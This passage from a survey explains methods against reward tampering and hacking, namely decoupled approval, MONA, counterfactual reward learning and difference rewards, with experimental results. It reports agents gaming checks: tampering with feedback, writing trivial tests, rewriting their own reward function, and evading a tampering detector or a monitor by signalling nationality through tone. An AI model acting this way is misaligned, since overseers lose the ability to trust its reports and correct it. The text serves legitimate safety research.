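The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers others by the same total. The corruption c therefore disappears from the average update, leaving the update that uncorrupted ratings would have given. With ordinary approval, c and ∇log π both depend on the same action, so the average cannot be split and the corruption remains.

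The result depends on several assumptions:

- Tampering adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about. If it replaced every rating with a 10, the overseer's opinion would be lost and no algorithm could recover it.
- The agent draws a and k independently, given the current state and policy.
- Each update uses only the current rating and gives no credit for later ones. Otherwise, the agent could gain by setting up opportunities to tamper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use this property in *MONA* to block hacks that take several steps.
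- The overseer's ratings are accurate and take long-term consequences into account. The corruption cancels without this, but the agent would learn the wrong behaviour.

The derivation also concerns only the average update. It does not guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy, or that a trained agent will avoid tampering in unfamiliar situations.

### An example with two actions

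Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The overseer gives work a 1 and tampering a 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. The agent is initially equally likely to do either, so the four combinations below are equally common. The policy is a standard two-action one, where ∇log π is +0.5 for work and −0.5 for tampering. The last column shows how far each combination pushes it towards work.

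| Carried out | Asked about | Rating received | Push towards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | −5.0 |

The average rating is 6 for questions about work and 5 for questions about tampering. The difference of 1 is the same as in the overseer's real ratings, and the average push is 0.25 towards work. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9, and the difference would still be 1. Ordinary approval produces only the first and last rows, where work is rated 1 and tampering is rated 10, and its average push is 2.25 towards tampering.

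The cancellation makes learning noisier. Individual pushes in the table are up to 22 times as large as their average, and their standard deviation is about 3.7, compared with 0.25 without corruption. Averaging out that much noise takes roughly 220 times as many ratings, although the noise decreases as the agent tampers less.

In the same example, the first assumption fails if tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. Work then always receives 1, while tampering receives, on average, 10 times the probability that the agent has just tampered. Training therefore favours work when that probability is below 10% and tampering when it is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may often work even when its formal assumptions don't hold, because an agent that rarely tampers at first will seldom draw the same tampering action twice in one step.

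In 100 runs of the original two-action problem from random starting points, agents trained with decoupled approval learned to favour work 95% of the time, while those trained with ordinary approval never did. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions, agents trained with decoupled approval always earned more than 80% of the overseer's own return, while those trained with ordinary approval did so in 35% of the environments.

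A version based on Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and usually chooses the highest, needed an extra correction. When tampering has the higher estimate, the agent often tampers and often asks about tampering. Over training, questions about tampering therefore coincide with inflated ratings, even though the draws at each step are independent. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by making updates smaller for questions the agent was more likely to ask. The agent learned to favour work in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it.

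### The 2020 experiments

Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where each feedback rating is stored as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the rating by moving a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a room with an apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The overseer was a neural network trained on the task with incorruptible rewards, and it did not specifically penalise tampering.

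| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with incorruptible rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

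Decoupled approval with policy gradients did as well as could be expected, since even an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from approval itself. Agents trained with ordinary approval did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered with them when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. This drop is probably real even though the averages come from only two training runs per method, because tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

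Before its penalty was added to the reward, the detector caught every episode that contained tampering by a separate agent trained with standard reinforcement learning. The agent trained with the penalty learned to tamper without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Wong and colleagues' coding agent later learned to get past its monitors in much the same way. The tampering rate was higher with the detector, but this does not show that the detector made tampering worse, since standard agents' rates varied by 20 points between runs.

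In another task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, decoupling did not reduce tampering. The agent tampered in 1% of episodes with ordinary approval and in 1% or 3% with decoupled approval, depending on the algorithm. The researchers had trained that task's overseer to disapprove of tampering. Decoupling may therefore matter most when the overseer does not recognise tampering, which is also when a penalty for it would be least reliable.

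### Later tests with language models

Later experiments on language models tested related kinds of separation rather than decoupled approval itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters do a task and then grade their own work. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an outside measure. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and was rewarded by its own grade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from the outside measure.

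Separating the grade from the reward cut the gap between the model's self-grade and its measured accuracy on summaries from about 0.92 to 0.55. The remaining gap may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, rather than overconfidence. ROUGE counts words shared with a reference summary, so a decent summary in different words can get a low score. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer was clear, the gap was close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it understood that they could affect its deployment.

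Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a subtler influence, in which the model's answer changes what the rater expects to happen. They trained shopping assistants that could see product features the customer could not. Ratings given straight after the conversation rewarded false assurances, such as a claim that a television had the resolution the customer needed. Their alternative uses another language model to simulate the purchase and its outcome, and shows the rater that outcome before they judge.

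They compared the two methods in a study with 200 people. Participants rated the assistants almost equally at first, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. But the regret rate was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1 and the cheapest suitable one as 1, the averages were −0.16 and 0.43. Letting raters see consequences can remove an influence they don't notice, though the consequences in this study were easy to define and simulate.

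It is less clear how often language models would tamper with rewards unprompted. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward function. They did so in less than 1% of trials in new environments, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The main uncertainty, according to the review, is whether this would happen outside such an artificial sequence of tasks. Wong and colleagues' agent learned to replace its own tests without such a sequence, but the researchers had deliberately left that loophole open.

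### When the agent can influence its own goal

Decoupled approval assumes that the overseer has settled views about each action, but an agent may have to learn its goal while already pursuing it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever answer comes back. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

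They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. For an unriggable process, the sum

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, and this must hold from any point the agent might reach. Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, P(h | π) is its probability under that policy, and e(h) is the average reward function the agent would hold after it. In the child's case, asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's, so the process is riggable.

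An agent that can rig its goal may choose an action that lowers its reward under every possible goal. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whatever the child's career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

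An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin flip assigns a chess program to white or black and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the program can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded for losing. Whether or not it swaps, each reward function has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it.

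Their remedy is to define the goal by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. Imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope *would* have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note achieves nothing. In symbols, if μ is the true environment and π₀ the default policy, then

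P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so its actions cannot change the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and the default policy is to go and ask the mother. The true goal is whatever she would say.

| What the parents would say | True reward, standard agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
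|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer random and independent | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing it settles the goal. In the second, it avoids both parents, leaves the goal unsettled and takes the banker's money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers scored both agents by its definition of the goal. Still, the standard agent avoids asking a question because it knows the answer would be inconvenient, which is a failure by any reasonable measure.

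Developers must choose the default policy for the counterfactual construction in advance, and a poor choice locks in a poor goal. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so protecting against rigging makes later correction harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that serves a user's initial preferences. If the user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would later have questioned them. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences count when a person's preferences change. Each either left room for undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many situations the best policy was to do nothing.

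### What decoupling leaves to the overseer

Some lasting corruption of feedback adds noise without favouring any action. In REALab, for example, moving one of the blocks shifted every later rating in the episode by the same amount. But a lasting change in what the overseer approves of does bias training. If an action happens to persuade the overseer that flattery is good service, decoupled approval gives no reward for the persuasion. The overseer now rates flattery more highly, though, so training makes the agent flatter more.

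The assumption about corruption is also less plausible for language models, because the agent has to show an answer to the overseer to ask about it, and a persuasive answer can mislead the overseer even if the agent never gives it to a user. The corruption then comes from k itself, so drawing a separately doesn't prevent it. The false assurances in Liang and colleagues' experiment influenced raters in this way.

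The overseer also has to judge actions without seeing their results. If a coding agent runs one program and asks about another, the overseer sees only what the first one did. Running the second program in an isolated copy of the system would help, but that program might tamper with the results of its own test. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger, more meaningful actions, since a person can judge "take the box to the loading bay" more easily than a motor command. But a larger action also leaves more room for tampering within it. They also mention AI assistance for the overseer, though if the agent under training provides it, the agent gains another way to influence the overseer.

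The agents in the 2020 experiments trained for roughly 100 million steps, and the simulated overseer gave a rating at each one. At ten seconds per rating, a person would need almost 280,000 hours to do the same, or about 140 years of full-time work. However, many of the agents stopped improving much earlier, and Uesato and colleagues cite other approval methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. A developer could also ask people about only a random sample of steps, though the agent would learn more slowly.

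Decoupled approval does not correct an honest overseer's mistakes. Suppose the overseer in the two-action example gives 2 points to a third action, producing a report that looks finished but contains invented figures. Decoupled approval removes the 10 points from tampering, but it then trains the agent to produce the report, because real work earns only 1 point.

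## Approving each step by its expected value instead of its result

Decoupled approval gives an action no credit for later ratings, so an agent gains nothing by setting up a high score in advance. In January 2025, Google DeepMind published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method built on this property. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA rates the action the agent carries out.

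*MONA* distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward and needs at least two of its steps to do so. The method targets only multi-step hacking and is meant to work even when nobody can recognise the hack.

### The term that disappears

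In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent at step i towards the action with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, E is an average over what might follow, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bracketed term lets a chess program learn to sacrifice a queen to win ten moves later, and it also lets an agent learn to prepare a hack.

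MONA removes the bracket and puts a forecast, A, in its place:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The approval, A, is the overseer's estimate of how much an action helps with the rest of the task, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action leads to. The developer cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual training algorithm on these steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking early steps that the overseer considers useful.

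*MONA* proves that, at each step, the agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### Easy tests, then easy code

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests based on a description of a problem, then writes a program and earns points for passing those tests. An overseer grades the tests from 0 to 1, and this grade counts a tenth as much as the program's score. The agent can write thorough tests, of which its program will pass 70%, or easy tests that even a useless program passes. If the overseer gives the thorough tests 0.9 and the easy ones 0.7, and γ is 1, the numbers are:

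| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests by 0.28. A stricter overseer would not fix this, because even if the thorough tests got a perfect grade and the easy ones got 0, the easy tests would still have the higher total, 1.00 to 0.80. MONA favours the thorough tests by only 0.02, but the program's score can no longer outweigh that lead.

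The overseer does not need to understand the hack, but it must rank the first step correctly. If it checked only whether each test was correct, it might give the easy tests 1.0 and the thorough ones 0.9, because they contain more mistakes. MONA would then favour the easy tests too. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, put a similar objection to Lindner, one of the method's developers. Lindner replied that the grader in their experiment, a language model told to check correctness, probably also had some preference for more comprehensive tests. The team did not try a grader that rewarded correctness alone.

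### The coding experiment

The researchers ran this two-step task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 Python problems, and kept another 500 for evaluation. The model already coded well, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. Both groups received the same rewards, including the grade for the tests. They differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the program's score as credit for writing the tests.

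The ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on good-quality hidden tests. The results appear only as training curves, without final scores. Both kinds of agent tried writing easy tests, but only ordinary training reinforced this. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent given a sorting problem wrote ten copies of one trivial test and a program that passed them without sorting anything. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

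Some agents also found a single-step hack, a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. MONA does not prevent this, because the whole hack happens in the second step. The researchers removed the incentive for it by penalising long programs.

### Loan decisions with a concealed attribute

In the second experiment, the agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. The agent is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. A monitor, another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads each summary and lowers the reward for any mention of nationality, even an indirect one.

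The data was designed so that ignoring nationality would lower the reward. The correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's income and expenses indicated the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored nearly 1, which they could do only by using nationality. Both kinds of agent kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of a possible 1. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers switched the nationality in each application and left everything else unchanged, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores did not.

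The experiment shows that rewarding the summary for the later decision produces a hidden signal that a monitor can miss, but it does not show that the monitor taught the ordinary agents to conceal nationality. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, yet the agent still conveyed it through tone without mentioning it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

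The task may also have been easy for MONA. Nothing rewarded its agents for including useful facts in the summary, yet they needed those facts to decide. When Filan asked why this worked, Lindner pointed out that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so an agent could repeat everything relevant. Lindner would expect worse decisions with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also rewarded relevance.

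### Longer plans on a grid

The third experiment used a much simpler agent, without a language model, so the researchers could study longer plans. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The researchers wanted one box in the hole, but the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

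To produce the approval ratings, they first trained a separate agent on the intended goal. They then rated each move by the reward this agent would be expected to earn afterwards. That agent would push in only one box whether or not the camera was blocked, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

The MONA paper also tested different optimisation horizons, meaning the number of steps over which the agent receives credit for later rewards. Ordinary training covers all 50 steps. With MONA's horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took fewer moves. When blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons remained safe.

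*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for neural-network versions of both agents, taken from Google DeepMind's released data.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera to score twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

MONA could also undo the hack. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA training taught it to push in one box instead. MONA therefore does not work only by steering the agent away from discovering the hack.

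The approval in this experiment came from an agent trained on the true goal, which a developer with a real task would not have. To imitate a less reliable overseer, the researchers added random noise to the ratings. More noise made the one-step agent less competent, but a somewhat longer horizon could make up for this without bringing back the hack. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly five to fifteen steps worked. Lindner also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. The experiment did not test a systematic bias towards moves that happen to set up a hack, which could do more damage.

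A longer horizon does not always improve results. Suppose one route gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first route. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9 and takes the second. With three steps, the totals are 91 and −91, so the agent takes the first route again. Because of examples like this, the researchers could not prove a general rule about how the horizon's length affects the tradeoff between safety and performance.

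The researchers planned the hack in each of the three tasks in advance. They also built a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could earn more by colluding. Agents given ordinary training never settled on collusion, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it, and the researchers reported the result as inconclusive. Lindner accepts that nobody would build a coding agent the way their experiment did, and wants most of all to see the method tested in realistic settings.

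### From forecasts to results

An overseer can base its approval on anything from its own judgement to a full trial of what happens next. *MONA* lists six options, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on its approval | Hacks that can earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | Those the overseer would plan to carry out |
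| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Those that look useful to the overseer |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Those the forecaster foresees but does not report |
| Finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and scores the result | Those the overseer might complete unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Any that work in the simulator |
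| Lets the agent finish in the real world and scores the result | Any that ordinary training would reward |

In the last case, the approval A equals the later rewards. This restores the missing bracketed term, so the two objectives are identical. In the coding example, the easy tests would again earn 0.07 + 1.00 = 1.07.

The hack can return well before that point. In a version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model and used the score of its decision as the approval. The agent received credit for only one step and could not coordinate with its own later steps. It still learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the frozen model responded to that tone.

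A forecast can have the same effect even when nobody carries out the later steps. *MONA* gives the example of an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will score. Some traders notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score. The overseer sees only the market price and approves the summary without learning why it will do well.

Filan points out that the danger is greatest when an overseer can foresee a high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the preparation, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is uncommon when a person imagines the future step by step. Delegation seems a plausible exception, though. If an agent proposes hiring a contractor to raise profits, the overseer may correctly predict higher profits without knowing how the contractor will raise them.

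Filan illustrates a related objection, from Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, with an AI system writing a book. A reader approves the first paragraph after imagining a finished book that sells well, without noticing that the book would be propaganda for AI. Lindner concedes that an agent with such a plan could earn full approval under MONA, but argues that training is unlikely to produce such an agent, because no early step would earn extra credit for serving the plan. That reply holds only if the overseer's forecast doesn't already include the plan's success, but the reader's forecast in the book example does include it.

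### When the overseer knows less than the agent

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why judging even a single step can be hard. The agent may have worked something out while choosing its action that the overseer does not know, even if the overseer is more intelligent.

Suppose an agent solves a sudoku that has many solutions and shows the overseer only some of the numbers. The overseer finds a different solution and cannot tell whether the agent's numbers belong to a valid solution, so it may reject a good step. The agent can fix this by showing its whole solution.

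Suppose the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but cannot detect such messages. It has to give every picture the same score, so it will approve some bad ones. An explanation helps less here, because decoding a message proves that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture contains no message.

The loan summaries resemble the cat pictures because the monitor read every word and still missed the signal. MONA succeeded without a better monitor because the agent got no reward for hiding the signal. If the hidden content had raised the approval for the summary itself, MONA would have rewarded that content.

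One proposed remedy is to make the agent explain its actions. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a suggestion by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to reward the agent for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. But a good explanation of a bad action lowers the rating, so the two parts of the reward conflict when the overseer most needs the information. An explanation also gives the agent another way to persuade the overseer, and *MONA* warns that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

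Many mistaken approvals do little harm because a later step can correct them. In a forum discussion of *MONA*, one of its developers imagines an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, it can approve going back at the next step, and the agent loses only a little time. The developer would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many such errors. But this reasoning does not apply to irreversible steps, such as sending a payment to a fraudster.

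The developer of a MONA system therefore has to choose the step size carefully. Lindner suggests the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people could not recover. Longer steps also require fewer approvals. An eight-hour task needs 8 if each step lasts an hour, but 480 if each lasts a minute. MONA saves some computation because it does not pass credit back through an episode, but Lindner expects collecting approvals to use more resources than this saves. The two language-model experiments did not need these extra resources because MONA used the same automated ratings as ordinary training.

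### Useful plans that the overseer cannot foresee

An overseer that approves only what it understands will also reject some excellent plans. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where its 37th move at first looked like a mistake to expert players. *MONA* acknowledges that the method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it. The researchers prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent will earn at least as much as the expert. It can earn more because it picks the best available action at every step, which the expert sometimes fails to do. Lindner, for example, often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent despite being unable to come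 up with it. A MONA agent may even be able to learn a move like the 37th. Filan, who follows computer Go, notes that the commentators found it unusual but did not dismiss it, and that people can often understand a surprising opening after looking about ten moves ahead.

The main defence of the restriction is that plans nobody can understand are also the risky ones. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only a proxy, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring. Suppose a brilliant plan gains 1 and a harmful one loses 20. Allowing a plan nobody understands is then worthwhile only if its chance of being brilliant is above 20/21, or about 95%. If a harmful plan loses only 1, the threshold falls to 50%.

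The argument is therefore convincing for an agent that manages a company's money, but much weaker for one that searches for proofs a computer can check. *MONA* takes a similar view and did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, arguing that developers could still detect and fix the hacks that mattered. In the forum discussion, one of the developers added that little serious reward hacking was occurring at the time. The July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute showed that this is no longer true. However, the institute did catch the cheating, so the argument that hacks can be detected has held up better.

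MONA removes only the reward for multi-step hacks, so an agent that acquired a goal of its own some other way could still choose a step that commits it to a harmful plan if the step looked good to the overseer.

### Replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one

The approval in the grid experiment came from an agent that already encoded the right behaviour. Heath replaced that agent with two small classifiers. One estimates the probability that a move belongs to an episode that ends as intended, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to an episode that ends in hacking. The move's approval is the first probability minus the second.

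In the best run with this overseer, the agent never hacked, but it pushed in a single box as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. No run with a learned overseer returned to frequent hacking, but this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task may also lack the competence to hack it. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once.

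The classifiers also had information that MONA is supposed to do without. The second classifier needed examples labelled as hacks to learn to predict hacking, and a developer who has those examples can penalise the hack directly. A more demanding test would train the overseer only on people's judgements of which moves look useful, then train the agent against it for the full million steps. The agent might become competent without hacking, or it might learn where the overseer's judgement is wrong.

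## Scoring an agent against what would have happened otherwise

MONA requires an overseer who can judge each step. A developer without one can instead compare the agent's result with a default, such as the result of doing nothing or of following an older policy that people trust. The developer then has to choose the default and estimate what would have happened under it.

### Difference rewards

One such comparison comes from research on teams of agents that share a score. If every agent receives the team's score, an idle agent on a good team earns as much as a productive one. A difference reward instead pays each agent

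D = G(what happened) − G(the same, with this agent's action replaced by a default)

where G is the team's score. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call the version with a fixed default the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived.

Suppose three agents look for bugs in one program, and G is the number of different bugs they report. The default is to report nothing.

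| Agent | Bugs found | Team's score without this agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3, 4 | 7 | 0 |

The team finds seven bugs, so a shared reward would give every agent 7. With the difference reward, agent C gets 0 because the others also found both of its bugs. If C instead searches elsewhere and finds an eighth bug, the team's score, G, rises from 7 to 8 and C's reward rises from 0 to 1. An agent's difference reward and G always rise together, whatever the default, because the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does.

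The subtraction also removes noise. If A happens to find two more bugs, a shared reward gives C two more points, and training reinforces whatever C had just done, whereas C's difference reward stays at 0. This matters more in large teams. For example, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a simulation in which 168 agents each choose a night to visit a bar, so one agent's choice has little effect on the total.

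*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) tested the idea on language models solving school mathematics problems, where a router picks one agent's answer. With nine agents, a difference reward led to faster learning than a shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, it had no clear advantage. The paper also shows why developers should not simply reward the agent whose answer the router picks. If two agents are both right and the router picks the first agent 80% of the time, that agent earns an average reward of 0.8, although the team would do equally well without it.

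### When G is a monitor's score

A difference reward inherits the faults of G. Suppose a language-model monitor counts the bugs, and agent C adds four invented ones that the monitor accepts. The monitor's score is now 11 with C and 7 without, so C earns 4, more than either of the agents that did useful work. If E is the monitor's error, then

difference in the monitor's score = true difference + E(what happened) − E(with the default)

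Errors that C did not cause appear in both E terms and cancel. If the monitor counts one of A's bugs twice, for example, C's reward does not change. But errors that C causes remain in full, and those are the ones that reward C for hacking.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove more generally that subtracting a term that does not depend on the agent's own output leaves the average training update unchanged. Corruption cancels in decoupled approval for the same reason. If a shared monitor score would train C to invent bugs, the difference reward will too, on average. Because the difference reward is less noisy, C might even learn to do so sooner.

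### A student experiment on splitting one reward

In the 2026 Stanford student project *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park tested whether the way a team splits a flawed reward affects how much the team games it. Park hypothesized that rewarding each agent for its effect on the monitor's score would keep the team closer to the real task, while grading each agent separately would give it a proxy of its own to exploit.

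Three agents based on Llama-3.1-8B solved programming problems together in a group chat. Park told them that the chat was private, but a weaker monitor model, Llama-3.2-3B, read everything and scored the work from 0 to 1 without seeing the tests. Park compared a shared reward, separate grades from the monitor, and a difference reward. The difference reward's default was a fresh contribution from the same agent, with the others' contributions unchanged. The results below are averages over five training runs, measured on 50 new problems.

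| Reward | Share of problems solved | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Team, difference reward | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The gap was much smaller with the difference reward, as Park predicted. The standard errors are 0.05 for this gap and 0.07 for the gap with a shared reward, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But separate grades did no worse than a shared reward, so the other half of the hypothesis has less support.

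A small gap does not mean that the monitor could recognise good code. Across all the teams, it gave failed programs an average score of 0.61 and correct ones 0.73. When a monitor scores good and bad code so similarly, a team can shrink the gap just by solving more problems. Given those averages, the expected gap is 0.08 for a team that solves 60% of problems and 0.19 for one that solves 48%. This accounts for about half of the difference between the bottom two rows of the table.

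The result also seems to conflict with Ben-Gal and Tong's proof, which implies that shared and difference rewards push agents in the same direction on average. The proof may not apply here because, as Park describes the training, each agent's credit multiplies an advantage already calculated from the team's score instead of replacing it. This makes updates small whenever an agent barely affects the monitor's score, so the difference-reward teams may have optimised less against the monitor. However, they improved almost as much on the training problems as the shared-reward teams did (13 percentage points compared with 15).

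Park reports no result for an untrained team on the new problems, so it is unclear whether the 60% is an improvement or only the absence of a decline. The experiment is tentative evidence that the splitting rule matters, but it does not show that difference rewards prevent hacking in general. The method also needs an extra monitor evaluation for each agent in every episode.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

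A developer can also use a whole policy as the default. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They call a proxy R̃ correlated with the true reward R if

r = average of [(R̃ − mean of R̃) / σ(R̃)] × [(R − mean of R) / σ(R)] > 0

where the averages, means and standard deviations (σ) cover the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

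In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commute time falls, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But the trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic sped up while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block a ramp this way, so the correlation in ordinary driving didn't reveal the problem.

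Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under the reference policy. The agent maximises

proxy reward − λ × √χ², with λ = σ(R̃) × √(1 − r²)

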